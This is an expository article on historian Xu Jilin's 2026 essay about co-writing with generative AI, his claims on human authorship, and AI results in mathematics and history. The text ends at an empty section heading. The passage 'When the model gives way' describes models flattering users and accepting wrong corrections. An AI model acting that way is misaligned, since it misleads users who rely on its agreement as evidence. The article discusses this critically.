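# Xu Jilin on ChatGPT, generative AI and the future of the humanities and education

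## Who Xu Jilin is and how his view of AI changed

Xu Jilin (许纪霖, born 1957) is a historian of modern Chinese thought at East China Normal University in Shanghai and one of China's best-known liberal public intellectuals. In September 2026 he published an essay on what he had learned from a year of heavy use of generative AI, which produces new text, images, slides or code on request. He wants to know what it leaves for people to do, especially historians and teachers. This has become a practical question in his field. *笔谈：数智时代人文学科的教育实践* (2026), a set of short pieces by humanities teachers on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), reports that universities in many countries are cutting humanities majors and closing research centres, and that people are again calling these subjects useless.

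As a young man, Xu had to work in the countryside under a state programme, and he began his degree only in 1978, after the university entrance examination was restored. These details come from the biographical note to *Xu Jilin on Sexuality, Boredom and Political Apathy Among China’s Youth* (2025), an interview with him by the Tencent Research Institute. Between 2000 and 2010 he spent time at Harvard, the University of Tokyo and several other institutions outside mainland China. In *Introduction to Xu Jilin*, the historian David Ownby credits him with dozens of books, hundreds of articles and about 650,000 blog readers before the authorities tightened control of blogs. Ownby calls him an establishment intellectual, "not a dissident", who criticises the cult of the state in terms that a Chinese author could defend openly. In their introduction to Xu's 2021 interview *Getting a Hold on Tradition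 Requires Building Cultural Consciousness*, Ownby and Freya Ge observe that liberals like Xu have changed topics under Xi Jinping rather than fall silent. Xu turned to American identity politics, Chinese youth and traditional culture. AI would fit that list, but there is no evidence that he took it up for that reason.

### Two earlier ideas

In his 2021 interview with the magazine *South Reviews*, Xu retold a story from the writer Wang Xiaobo, in which an elderly teacher tells his advanced class that what he is about to teach them is useless, but really good. Xu explains the remark using the German thinker Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality, which is reasoning about means, and value rationality, which is acting from what one holds to be good in itself. Instrumental rationality gathers useful knowledge, which Xu compares to a toolbox of hammers and wrenches. One picks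 whichever tool suits the job, and none has any worth of its own. Value rationality leads to good knowledge, which gives a person meaning and direction. Xu counts history, philosophy and religion as good knowledge, which one stores up and brings out at the right time.

The line is less sharp than the toolbox image suggests. Xu himself invokes the "usefulness of the useless", a phrase from the ancient Daoist Zhuangzi, and cites a popular Harvard course on ancient Chinese ethical and political theory. He says its students hope to open their minds, understand the people they talk to and think more critically, all of which are uses. The difference probably depends more on what someone wants from a piece of knowledge than on its subject, and a summary of Homer could serve either purpose. Xu gave this interview before ChatGPT existed and did not have AI in mind, but his scheme would seem to put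 a language model in the toolbox, a description he resisted in 2026.

In *Redimensioning the Enlightenment*, Xu also considered how intellectuals might reach a younger generation, and named Chinese colleagues who he thinks already do. He thinks this is hard partly because young Chinese have had a different experience of the world. When they travel abroad, they find many countries behind China in material comfort and city management. One person born in the 1990s told him about tearing up when they saw the Chinese flag in Shanghai airport. The translator, who had spent many hours lecturing to students who were looking at Facebook, was not optimistic but had no better remedy to offer.

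In July 2020 Xu moderated the discussion published as *Houlang and Houlang Culture*, about a controversial video on Chinese youth, with one guest each from the generations born in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. In the Tencent interview, published in January 2025, he argued that people born in the 1990s and 2000s no longer believe in any grand narratives. Censors removed the interview soon after it was published, according to *Xu Jilin on Chinese Young People and Grand Narratives* (2025), a note on Ownby's translation site, Reading the China Dream. In the second part of the interview, translated into English as *Xu Jilin on China's Intellectuals and the Rise of the Private Sphere*, Xu quotes a friend's advice to "Have grand ideals, but do small things" and places his hope mainly in private life.

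### What a large language model does

ChatGPT, Doubao (豆包, the assistant of the Chinese company ByteDance) and DeepSeek all run on large language models, AI systems that their makers train on vast amounts of text to continue and produce text. Yu Yue, who teaches at the Yuelu Academy in Hunan, gives a plain account in the 凤凰网 collection: a language model is a statistical model that calculates the probability of a text, and its core task is to predict the next word from the words so far. The two halves of that definition belong together, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the light of everything before it:

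P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

During training, the software computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, then adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the one that actually follows more probable. Developers usually train the model further on human judgements of its answers so that it behaves as an assistant. To write, the model selects a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A probable continuation can still be false, which is one source of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Current assistants can also search the web and run other programs.

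### From observer to user

The dated record of Xu's views on AI comes from one text. In *AI送给今年教师节的最好礼物* ("The best gift AI gave this Teachers' Day"), Xu (2026) described his year with AI. The Shanghai news platform Shangguan News (上观新闻) published the essay on 11 September, the day after the holiday. Its main claim is that AI greatly extends what a person can do, provided that the person keeps the final decision. Xu has long worried about reaching young people, and the essay's style suits that concern. He writes about slides, posters and a Christopher Nolan film, and he borrows youth slang, including "top student" (学霸, *xueba*), which he uses for AI throughout.

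Two years earlier, he recalls, he discussed AI only at the level of ideas. He asked how great a revolution it was in human history, whether it would replace human labour, and whether it was a blessing or a curse for civilisation. He writes that he was still a clear-headed bystander then. The only evidence for this stage, which would fall around the autumn of 2024, is his own recollection in 2026. He lists the questions but not the answers he gave at the time, so it would be unsafe to conclude that he was either optimistic or alarmed.

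In the past year Xu tried several Chinese models, used Doubao most, and found that he could no longer do without AI, just as people found ten years earlier that they could not do without their phones. He also gives a competitive reason for using AI, which he compares to a high-speed train, writing that people either move with the times or are left behind. Since he cannot beat AI, he has decided to embrace it.

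The change was probably less abrupt than this. Later in the essay Xu says he has used AI for two years, and that in the past he would at most have it check an article he had already finished, so the bystander seems to have been a light user. In the last year he has started using AI earlier in his work. He now consults it before he has a framework and lets it write the first draft, a method he calls co-writing (共创).

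Xu answers the first of the three questions directly, claiming that AI is a third great revolution. On labour, he answers from his own experience that AI has not replaced him. But he also reports that graduate students used to make the posters for his two livestreams a month, and that Doubao now makes them. A student admired the result and told him that he had got ahead of them. The example is small, and the students may have been glad to be rid of the chore. Still, the work passed from junior people to a machine while the professor kept his own, so his experience is little evidence that their work is safe.

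Xu starts by asking whether AI is a blessing or a curse for civilisation, but his answer is about individuals. He concludes that AI is the best partner for a person with a mind of their own and the deepest ditch for a person without one. This is sensible advice for users, but it cannot settle his original question, because some effects of a technology reach people however well they use it. A careful translator, for example, can still lose commissions. In 2021, speaking about progress in general, Xu said he leaned towards the "two-track evolution" of the early twentieth-century thinker Zhang Taiyan, in which good and evil both keep developing, so that every advance brings some harm and people can only try to reduce it. In the AI essay he warns of hallucination and flattery, but does not set out the harms of AI in this way. He also does not discuss who trains the models or what political limits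 their makers observe, a noticeable omission for a critic of state power whose own interview had been taken down by censors. He may have been cautious, or the subject may simply not have suited a cheerful holiday piece about teaching.

### The third revolution

Xu opens the essay by calling AI the third great revolution in the history of human civilisation and saying that his generation is very lucky to be living through it. He does not name the first two or explain why he counts three. Agriculture and industry are the obvious candidates, but a historian of thought might equally have writing and printing in mind. The first pair would make AI a new way of producing things, to be judged by its effects on work and wealth. The second would make it a change in how people keep and pass on what they know. This reading fits the rest of the essay better, since Xu most admires AI's ability to compress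 existing knowledge and return it within minutes.

Xu's own experience gives little support to either reading. He cannot do without AI, which shows that it has become a habit, but he says the same of the phone. If dependence were the measure of historical importance, the smartphone would be a revolution of the same order. His claim may well be right, but he asserts it without arguing for it.

### The little finger and the cyborg

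To illustrate how dependent people are on phones and AI, Xu often asks audiences at his talks whether they would rather never use a phone or AI again or have a little finger cut off. He reports that people are taken aback at first, but that many then say they would rather lose the finger.

From this he concludes that AI has become an extension of the body and a lever for human abilities, no longer an external tool, and that whoever does without it will certainly be left behind. He writes that "cyborgisation" (赛博格化), the merging of organism and machine, sounds like science fiction but has quietly happened step by step, since phones and AI are already part of our bodies.

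The question can't support that conclusion. It asks about AI and the phone together, and people in Chinese cities also use their phones as wallets, tickets and address books, so the answers don't show what anyone would give up for AI alone. Xu doesn't report how many people gave each answer, and they could say they would accept an amputation without having to go through with it. More fundamentally, willingness to trade a body part for something shows how much people value it, but doesn't make it part of them. A parent might give up a finger to keep a child safe, even though the child is a separate person.

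The cyborg claim can be read more generously. A blind person's cane can count as an extension of the body in practice, because it is always at hand and its user attends to the pavement rather than the cane. Phones come close to this, but AI as Xu uses it does not. He goes over its slides page by page and sends its drafts back for revision, as one would with an assistant's work. Elsewhere in the essay he calls AI a conversation partner, an opponent and at times a bad friend. His central advice is that users must hold on to their subjecthood (主体性, *zhutixing*) by knowing what they want and making the decisions. That requires a boundary between person and machine, which the cyborg claim removes. The image of the lever fits his advice better because a user can put a lever down.

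The Chinese scholars Wei and Ma draw the boundary more carefully in *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology*. They agree with Xu about the phone. In their account, internet platforms first established the cyborg as a way of thinking, mobile devices then made it an everyday matter, and a more equal relation between people and technology is now taking shape. But they deny that a "post-human" era has arrived, because these technologies have not fundamentally changed the form of people's daily lives. Xu never uses the term "post-human", so the disagreement is only partial. His examples also fit their more modest description, since he prepares lectures and sorts through new books faster than before, but professors already did both. Wei and Ma also fear that living with such devices will make people's ways of life more alike, and one remedy they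 propose is to slow down deliberately. Xu shares some of this fear, at least about prose, and expects mediocre work from anyone who gives AI a title and accepts the result.

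## What Xu says people must keep for themselves

Xu's warning about mediocre work rests on a division of labour in which a person who writes with AI must keep the question, the framework for answering it and the final decision about what stays in the text, while the model can do much of the rest. Xu ends his September essay with three statements he says he believes more and more: questions are worth more than answers, people should be architects and not mouthpieces, and a human must strike the last blow of the hammer.

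Xu had made much the same case seven weeks earlier, on 25 July 2026, at the Hangzhou launch of a book of his public conversations. He said that AI was competing with people for subjecthood, and that he had felt this keenly when writing with it. He argued that people should act as architects, supplying the question and the framework before letting AI help produce the text. He called this a partnership of "mutual subjects" (互为主体). In September he still compared co-writing to a love affair in which both sides run towards each other, but he added that cooperation and contest are different, and that people must keep control in their own hands. It is hard to see how the model could be an equal subject under that rule. The September wording fits his working method better, since he can overrule any decision the model makes.

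Xu's argument is about who directs the work, so it would not fail if a model turned out to have feelings or sound values. He does not reserve feeling, moral values or lived experience for people in either text. Sun Zhouxing, a philosopher at Zhejiang University who shared the stage with him in Hangzhou, came closer to doing so when he said that people would still provide awareness of problems, imagination and the final personal expression, while AI did the preliminary work of generalising and formalising.

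Xu's position needs a reason why the person, rather than the AI, should direct the work. Sun also predicted that the "global brain" AI is building will surpass every individual in intelligence. If he is right, people can't justify having the final say by claiming to know more, though they could still argue that an author signs the text and has to answer for it. Xu mostly argues from knowledge, relying on what a scholar knows in his own field.

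### Why the question matters

Xu observes that AI works in set patterns derived from algorithms, probability and inference. That is good enough for official documents, he thinks, but a distinctive question, structure or angle has to come from the user. The way a language model writes supports him, because the words from which it predicts the next one include the user's request. If *q* is the question, *f* the framework and *s* any sources the user supplies, the model in effect draws its text from

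P(text | q, f, s)

A model given only a title has very little to go on, so it tends to produce the most common treatment of the subject. Each added requirement makes some common treatments less likely and some unusual ones more likely. This explains how two people can get very different work from the same model, and why Xu says that a silly question gets a silly reply. Adding requirements doesn't guarantee quality, though, because an odd request can produce nonsense.

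Many students do not ask the kind of question he has in mind. In *学会提问* ("Learn to Question"), He Shanyun and Shen Yan (2025) analysed undergraduates' conversations with generative AI and coded each question by its cognitive level. Most questions were at the two lowest levels, recalling facts and understanding them. One at the lowest level was about the year of the latest edition of a global education report. The students mostly asked a first question, extended it or rephrased it. They less often assessed the reply or gave the model further instructions, and seldom gave it a role to play or material to work from.

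Students with more experience with AI had more high-level exchanges. Practice may have taught them to ask better questions, or better questioners may have used AI more. He and Shen graded the students' questions, so their results don't show how much better the answers became. The results do suggest that many users have yet to learn the skill Xu relies on.

### Knowing what one does not want

Xu sets a low minimum for subjecthood. Before using AI, he writes, people must at least know what they don't want. Otherwise they can only wait for AI to lead them into a ditch. Knowing what they do want is better still, and he calls this subjecthood in the full sense.

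The minimum is sensible because people can often reject a draft before they can describe a good one. An editor may see at once that an opening is pompous but need an afternoon to find a better one. A user with even a few firm dislikes has grounds for sending work back, and is less likely to accept it just because it is fluent. Xu, for example, tells the model not to add or remove any content in his slides, because it tends to pad them with what he calls "correct nonsense".

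But the test protects a writer's taste and purpose much better than it protects accuracy. A wrong date in a well-made sentence may not conflict with anything the writer wanted to say, so the test won't catch it. Someone may know exactly what they want to argue, reject every draft that strays from it, and still end up with a distinctive essay full of errors. Xu needs a separate check on facts, which he includes at the end of his procedure.

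### Co-writing step by step

Xu describes himself as the chief designer and architect when he co-writes with a model, and he works in four steps. First, he asks the model about the theme to get ideas from its answer. Then he builds the framework he needs in as much detail as possible, because the detail limits what the model can write about. In the third step, he gives the model his own exclusive material if the subject calls for it, and has it write a first draft.

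The fourth step is the longest. He goes over the draft repeatedly, removes the "AI flavour", and sends passages that lack depth back to the model. He then gives the final version to at least two large language models to proofread and fact-check.

He admits that all this may not be much faster than writing by hand, and may even take longer. But he says it gives him breadth, because the model has distilled almost everything humanity knows about the theme, and no single author, however learned, can match its range.

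"Almost everything" is too strong. A model can't have learned from a letter that nobody has published or digitised, and Xu's third step would be pointless if it had. It is more plausible to claim only that a model can quickly point to a neighbouring field or an objection that the writer would not have thought of. Xu offers no comparison of articles written with and without AI, so readers have only his word that the result is better. His admission about time makes his judgement more credible, since someone who merely wanted to promote AI would have claimed to save hours. It also shows that much of the time the model saves in drafting goes back into directing, revising and checking. A writer who adopts the method to save time will be tempted to cut that work.

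### The conversation about Odysseus

Xu's best example of a good question comes from watching Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey*, which he saw twice. He found in it layers of Homer, Greek learning, modern philosophy, post-war moral trauma and existentialism. He says that, as a historian of Chinese thought, he knows only the basics of the Western material. In the past he would have had to catch up by reading books, but this time he had a long conversation with AI.

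Xu wanted to know what kind of man Odysseus is. He writes that Homer's Odysseus is full of tricks and worldly desires, while Nolan's is plainly modern, with a heavy heart and a moral wound. Xu therefore asked whether Nolan's Odysseus is closer to Oedipus in Greek tragedy, to a person who follows Max Weber's ethic of responsibility, or to the existentialists' idea of a human being.

This is a much better question than "explain the film", because each comparison calls for different evidence. Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother without knowing who they are, so to compare Odysseus with him we need to know what Odysseus knew when he acted. Weber's ethic of responsibility requires people to answer for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, so we also need to know what Odysseus could have foreseen. An existentialist would look at how he chooses and whether he admits that the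 choice is his own. A model given all three comparisons has a definite task and can bring together material that a general summary would leave scattered.

Xu compares the exchange to a small academic symposium with an all-knowing top student, and says that no colleague is all-knowing, always available and never impatient. But he doesn't report the model's answers or which of the three comparisons he finally preferred. So the example shows how a question can direct a conversation, but not that the conversation reached a good interpretation.

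Homer's Odysseus is a burdened man as well as a trickster, so the burdened Odysseus is less modern than the contrast in Xu's question implies. When he first appears in the poem, he is weeping on Calypso's shore. He weeps again when a bard sings about the fall of Troy, and Homer compares him to a woman crying over her husband's body as enemy soldiers drag her into slavery. A good discussion partner would have challenged Xu's assumption, and perhaps the model did. But a model continues a text that includes the user's assumptions, so mistakes in the question can affect the answer as easily as insights can.

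### The referee and the replay

Xu thinks AI should have the role of a video assistant referee (VAR) in football, while people, like the referee on the pitch, make the final decision. At the World Cup, the VAR watches the match on screens and can alert the referee to a possible mistake. The referee may then look at the replay, and decides by combining what it shows with what he saw himself.

Xu applies this to his own research. If he asks AI about a historical view, the answer may be that most scholars accept it but a newer view now exists, with references attached. He regards this as a literature search that the model has done for him. Whether to adopt the newer view is still his decision.

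The comparison shows how someone can rely on help without giving up authority, but the two cases differ in two important ways. A replay is a recording of the incident, whereas a model's reply is newly written text that may refer to an article that does not exist or that argues something else. The historian's equivalent of the replay is the article itself, so he has to open it. The referee's decision also settles the match under the rules even when it is wrong, while a historian's final say makes him responsible for his conclusion but does not make it true.

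The order of events also differs. A referee makes a decision before the video assistant steps in, but in Xu's procedure the model answers before he has a framework, and its answer may influence the one he builds. He accepts this as long as the final structure is the writer's own, but writers may find it hard to tell which ideas they would have had without the model. In Hangzhou he recommended starting with the person's own question and framework, which is safer. A writer can do this by writing a rough outline before asking the model anything.

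### When the model gives way

Xu writes that AI is at times a bad friend because it hallucinates. More often, he says, it behaves like a *tiangou* (舔狗, literally "licking dog"), internet slang for someone who fawns on another person. A model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user is known as sycophancy. Xu warns that a user without a sense of subjecthood will go in the wrong direction along with the model, but he says AI adjusts at once if the user can correct it.

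That last remark is less reassuring than he intends. A model that readily agrees with its user may accept a wrong correction as quickly as a right one, and may apologise just as politely both times. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a model accepts 95 of every 100 right corrections and 80 of every 100 wrong ones. A user who thinks there is an even chance that he is right then sees the model give way. The probability that he is right rises only to

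95 / (95 + 80) ≈ 54%

So he has learned almost nothing from the model's agreement. The real rates will differ between models and subjects, but a model's agreement is evidence that a correction is right only if the model rejects wrong corrections much more often than right ones.

Xu could reply that he meant users who can correct the model because they already know the answer. A compliant model is convenient for them, since they can correct it without an argument. But users are protected only where they know enough to notice the error, and Xu also says that AI helps him most outside his specialism, where he is least able to correct it. In the Odysseus conversation, he might have talked the model into a wrong reading of Homer and taken its agreement as support.

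### What two more models can catch

The last step of Xu's procedure should help here, because a second model was not part of the conversation and has no history of agreeing with him. It works best if he asks whether a claim is true without revealing which answer he hopes for.

How much the extra checks add depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each of two models misses a share *m* of the errors in a text, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

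m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose each model misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent (*r* = 0), only 1% of the errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do, and with a correlation of 1, 10% do, so the second model adds nothing.

The misses are probably not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This measure avoids counting two models as similar merely because both are often right. The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture (the underlying design). Other measures of agreement gave similar results.

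One weakness of the measure is that it treats all wrong answers alike. Some are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may choose them for that reason, so part of the overlap may come from the questions. Choosing an option is also a different task from checking an essay on Chinese intellectual history, so the result doesn't show how many errors Xu's own two checkers would miss. Xu asks for at least two models. Given this result, he should also ask that they come from different companies, which he doesn't do. Even then, the two most accurate models available may share more mistakes than he would expect.

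Most of his procedure survives these objections, though some parts serve a different purpose from the one he gives them. His question and framework still make the text his own, and his repeated revision still removes what he doesn't want. The two models still help him find slips, and their disagreements show him what to check. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers, and a model's acceptance of his correction is weaker still. He has to check any claim that matters against the source. In his own field he often has the source already, since he gives the model his own material in the third step. To check claims about Odysseus, he would have to go back to the books that the conversation had replaced.

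## Whether AI can originate ideas or match a specialist

Xu is comfortable letting a model draft for him partly because he believes it can't go beyond what people already know or outperform a specialist in their own field. Both are claims about what AI can do, so evidence can count against them.

### The top student and the master

Xu calls AI a top student because he thinks it has taken the skill of distilling and reproducing existing knowledge to the limit, but he says a top student cannot become a master. He sees innovation as building on existing knowledge rather than making something from nothing. An innovator first absorbs what others have worked out and then goes one step further. AI can help people absorb that knowledge, but they have to take the further step themselves.

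This is a modest picture of innovation, which makes the claim easy to test. A model could refute it by adding one step that nobody had taken before, without founding a school of thought. Three days before Xu's essay appeared, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced a result of this kind.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, had proved that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. The agents took 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which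 a computer checks every step.

The main idea came from the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build the flow from infinitely many layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and together the layers produce the infinite speed. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to one that isn't smooth, and their combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The agents overcame this obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI corrected itself and acknowledged their contribution, according to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026).

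The agents innovated by Xu's own definition, because they built on a method that other people had invented and took a step that its inventors had not managed. Xu could answer that inventing the method was the master's work and that the agents only did the finishing. That describes this case fairly, but it sets a higher standard than his essay does.

People chose the problem. OpenAI's staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set their system to work on all the open ones. They assigned the proof and disproof versions to separate groups of agents. When a smaller group settled a related question about frictionless fluids, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and they later passed useful ideas between groups. This fits Xu's rule that people should set the question, but it doesn't show that finding a good question was the hard part.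 Trying every open problem on a famous list takes more money than insight, and an OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

### The invariant subspace problem

People can take less of the credit for a result from December. A linear operator *T* moves the points of a space by a fixed rule, and a subspace *M* is invariant if *T* never moves a point of *M* outside it. Every linear operator on a complex space with finitely many dimensions has an invariant subspace, such as the line through an eigenvector, a vector that *T* only stretches or rotates within its own line. In infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, lengths and angles still behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. The open question was whether every bounded operator there has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

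Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recalls that two experts, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo, announced a positive answer to the invariant subspace problem in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no.

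The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that such an *M* exists, and take a nonzero *x* in *M* and a nonzero *y* at right angles to everything in *M*. Applying *T* repeatedly to *x*, and adding up multiples of the results, never leads out of *M*. So for every polynomial *p*,

⟨p(T)x, y⟩ = 0

Claude built *T* so that, for any nonzero *x* and *y*, some polynomial makes this number nonzero. Therefore, no such *M* can exist.

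Claude also borrowed an idea, but from another AI. An OpenAI model had built an operator *T* without hyperinvariant subspaces, subspaces that stay invariant under every operator that commutes with *T*. That is an easier problem, because such an operator may still have ordinary invariant subspaces. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which sorts OpenAI's AI-made mathematics into new and reused parts, lists several older theorems behind this result but classes its central device as "New as a construction". Claude found the idea on 5 November in a survey by Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University and had its own proof nine days later, according to 网易's *Anthropic宣称攻克希尔伯特空间“不变子空间问题”，近百年数学悬案迎来AI反例？* (2026).

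Claude's change to OpenAI's design was a real idea, and most supervisors would call it original if a doctoral student had made it. OpenAI's design kept copies of a building block apart with projections that commute with the operator. The range of any such projection is an invariant subspace, so the design could not have settled the harder question. Claude instead tied the copies together with small perturbations, strong enough to break up the local structure but weak enough for the whole construction to converge.

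Mathematicians had posed the question by the 1930s, so the model did not invent this problem either. Xu's claim holds in mathematics only to the extent that people still supply the famous questions and, in the Navier–Stokes case, supplied the founding method. His statement that only people can go beyond existing knowledge is false in that field.

Xu's comparison of AI to a top student was reasonable not long ago. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the New York Times reporter Metz quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on an AI solution from January 2026, which resembled earlier human work. Tao compared the AI to "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test", which is almost exactly Xu's comparison, but the later results go beyond that description.

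### Why history is a harder test

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Metz explains that companies train their models by trial and error on thousands of problems, rewarding whatever leads to a right answer. This training is difficult in philosophy or ethics, where people can't easily define a right answer.

A reliable check also makes large numbers of attempts worth having. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

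1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten thousand succeeds is above 99.99%, and a proof checker can identify it. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts were not independent, but they still needed a way to tell success from failure. A historian with ten thousand interpretations of the same archive, ten of them good, would have no such checker and would have to read them all, then defend the choice to colleagues.

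Even in mathematics, someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. In Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the auditors unfolded the definitions in Claude's Lean proof and found that it addresses the Hilbert-space problem. Three proof checkers accepted the proof. No comparable check exists for an explanation of why Chinese liberalism lost ground in the 1940s. Historians judge how well an explanation accounts for the sources, and they may disagree for generations.

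So Xu might be wrong about innovation in general and still be right about his own subject. The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, is more hopeful about AI than Xu is. After trying the models GPT-6 and Opus 5.5, Breen predicted that groups of historians working with them would make numerous advances in knowledge and interpretation. He says this was not true a year earlier. But he thinks the models do best where experts have already identified the problem, the data are digitised and, above all, someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Much of intellectual history does not meet that last condition.

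### What the ciphers show

Solutions to old ciphers can often be checked, because a wrong key usually produces nonsense. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, gave the AI model GPT-6 Astra one blurry scan of a coded military letter from 1809, addressed to Napoleon's general Marmont. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, work normally split between different specialists. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) adds that code-breakers regard AI as a turning point, though some regret that long-unsolved puzzles are now solved so easily.

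The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, thinks AI is good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing. The solution in his own example, a two-line cipher about 370 years old, is less certain than that of the Napoleonic letter. A reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation. Several keys may turn two lines into something passable, but a wrong key is unlikely to turn a long letter into connected prose.

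Church's result challenges Xu's view of expertise, since an engineer with a general-purpose model did what specialists had not done in two centuries. But once the letter is readable, a historian still has to ask why the order was sent, whether Marmont acted on it and what it changes in the accepted account of the war.

### The general practitioner and the specialist

Xu writes that AI, however strong, cannot beat scholars in their own fields. He compares AI to a general practitioner, who has to refer complicated cases to a specialist. The specialist's strength is having exclusive sources, views and frameworks.

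An exclusive source gives a scholar an advantage in access only until someone else sees the document. At a Fudan University workshop in October 2026, the historian Wang Chuangchuang said that many key sources are still unpublished, undigitised or closed to the models, which supports Xu for now. But Wang also urged institutions, libraries and scholars to build large shared collections (澎湃新闻, *复旦人工智能与史学研究工作坊*, 2026), which would reduce the advantage. Xu also gives up some of this advantage whenever he gives a model his own material before it drafts.

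Software is also making it easier to use archives that once required years of training. In *AI Historiographical Thinking*, the Fudan historians Xiao and Gao (2026) describe Transkribus, a platform that learns from sample transcriptions and then transcribes the remaining pages. Researchers in Amsterdam have used other software on the wills of the Dutch East India Company to find people whom earlier cataloguers had overlooked or misfiled. The Ithaca model restored damaged ancient inscriptions with 62% accuracy alone and 72% with historians, which was better than either achieved separately. This result supports Xu's preference for working together, but it doesn't show that the specialist is the stronger partner.

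Xu has better support on exclusive views and frameworks, which depend on skill in interpretation. Ye Gen, a doctoral student who is helping to build a model for research on early Chinese civilisation, told the workshop that AI gathers material very well but reasons less well. He said its output is closer to a report than to an original paper, and may stay mediocre even after someone breaks down a scholar's way of arguing and teaches it to the model. Zhang Guangwei described a system that extracts relationships from the Medici family's letters, matches each one to a sentence in the text and sends the unmatched ones to a researcher. The system automates the search for evidence but leaves the historical judgement to people.

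One of the four kinds of hallucination Wang listed occurs when a model surveys the literature and smooths over disputes among scholars. Xu relies on AI to identify which view is accepted and which is new, so such a survey could hide disagreement he needs to know about.

These are reports from experienced users, and nobody at the workshop described a blind comparison between a model and a specialist. Xiao and Gao do cite HiST-LLM, a test covering 600 past societies, in which the best of seven models answered only 46% of questions correctly. But they submitted their paper in June 2025, and those models are now several generations old.

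### Egypt, Cambodia and other places outside his field

Xu says AI helps a great deal outside a scholar's specialism, and gives the example of preparing lectures for the study tours he has led to Spain, Italy, the Balkans, Cambodia and Egypt. AI first sets up a framework, which he uses to guide his reading. He then fills in the detail and adds comparisons with China and other civilisations.

The comparisons are a real contribution, because few guides to Egypt know Chinese history as well as Xu does. But the model now supplies the first framework, which he otherwise tells people to supply themselves. This calls for care, because Xiao and Gao report that models' knowledge of sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania was weaker than their knowledge of Europe, North America and East Asia. They also report that answers about colonial Africa relied on European travellers' accounts and neglected recent research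 from local oral sources. A framework for Cambodian history might rely on French colonial writing in the same way, and Xu would be less likely to notice this than a similar bias about Shanghai.

### Xu Ben on handmade scholarship

Another Chinese humanist, Xu Ben (徐贲), an emeritus professor of English at Saint Mary's College of California, has thought harder about where a specialist's skill comes from. In November 2026 the Beijing News (新京报) asked him whether "handmade" (手搓) research in the humanities will slowly disappear. Xu Ben writes with AI himself and thinks a return to scholarship untouched by AI is almost impossible.

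He sees a larger role for AI in discovery than Xu Jilin does, because it can connect fields that no single scholar has time to master. But he treats these connections as leads, and says a researcher must still judge whether they have a basis in history and logic and whether they explain anything.

Xu Ben sees firmer limits on AI in fieldwork. When police raided an illegal cockfight in Bali, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz and his wife fled with the villagers and hid in a stranger's yard, and the shared escape won them the villagers' trust. Xu Ben says a model could add up the bets but could not tell a twitch of the eye from a meaningful wink. A model might be able to tell them apart if it had a good enough description. But somebody had to be there to produce that description, so his example is stronger as a point about access.

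The interviewer asked about the reading cards that older historians copied out by hand. Xu Ben agreed that this drudgery had trained them. They came to know their material by copying and sorting it, and could connect a seemingly trivial detail with another document years later. He calls this an apprentice paradox, because advanced work with AI needs people with advanced judgement, which they used to develop through seemingly low-level labour. He therefore expects established scholars to gain most. If he is right, Xu Jilin's confidence in specialists is justified for his own generation, but the next one will have the same advantage only if it still does enough of that labour.

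### What would count against Xu

Weaknesses in today's models can't show that AI will lose to specialists "however strong" it becomes. Xu's claim about the present is easier to test. Researchers could give a model and a specialist in modern Chinese thought the same newly digitised papers, which neither has seen, and let each choose a question and write an interpretation. Other specialists, without knowing who wrote each essay, would then check the citations and judge what each essay adds. If they repeatedly found the model's readings as new and as well supported as the specialist's, then of Xu's exclusive sources, views and frameworks, only the sources would still set him apart.

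Fluent prose can impress a panel, so the evidence would be even stronger if historians kept using a model's interpretation after testing it against documents the model had never seen. Another solved cipher would not settle the question, because a cipher has a checkable answer. A fine essay co-written by Xu would not settle it either, because he would have supplied the framework.

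## What Xu's view means for teachers and students

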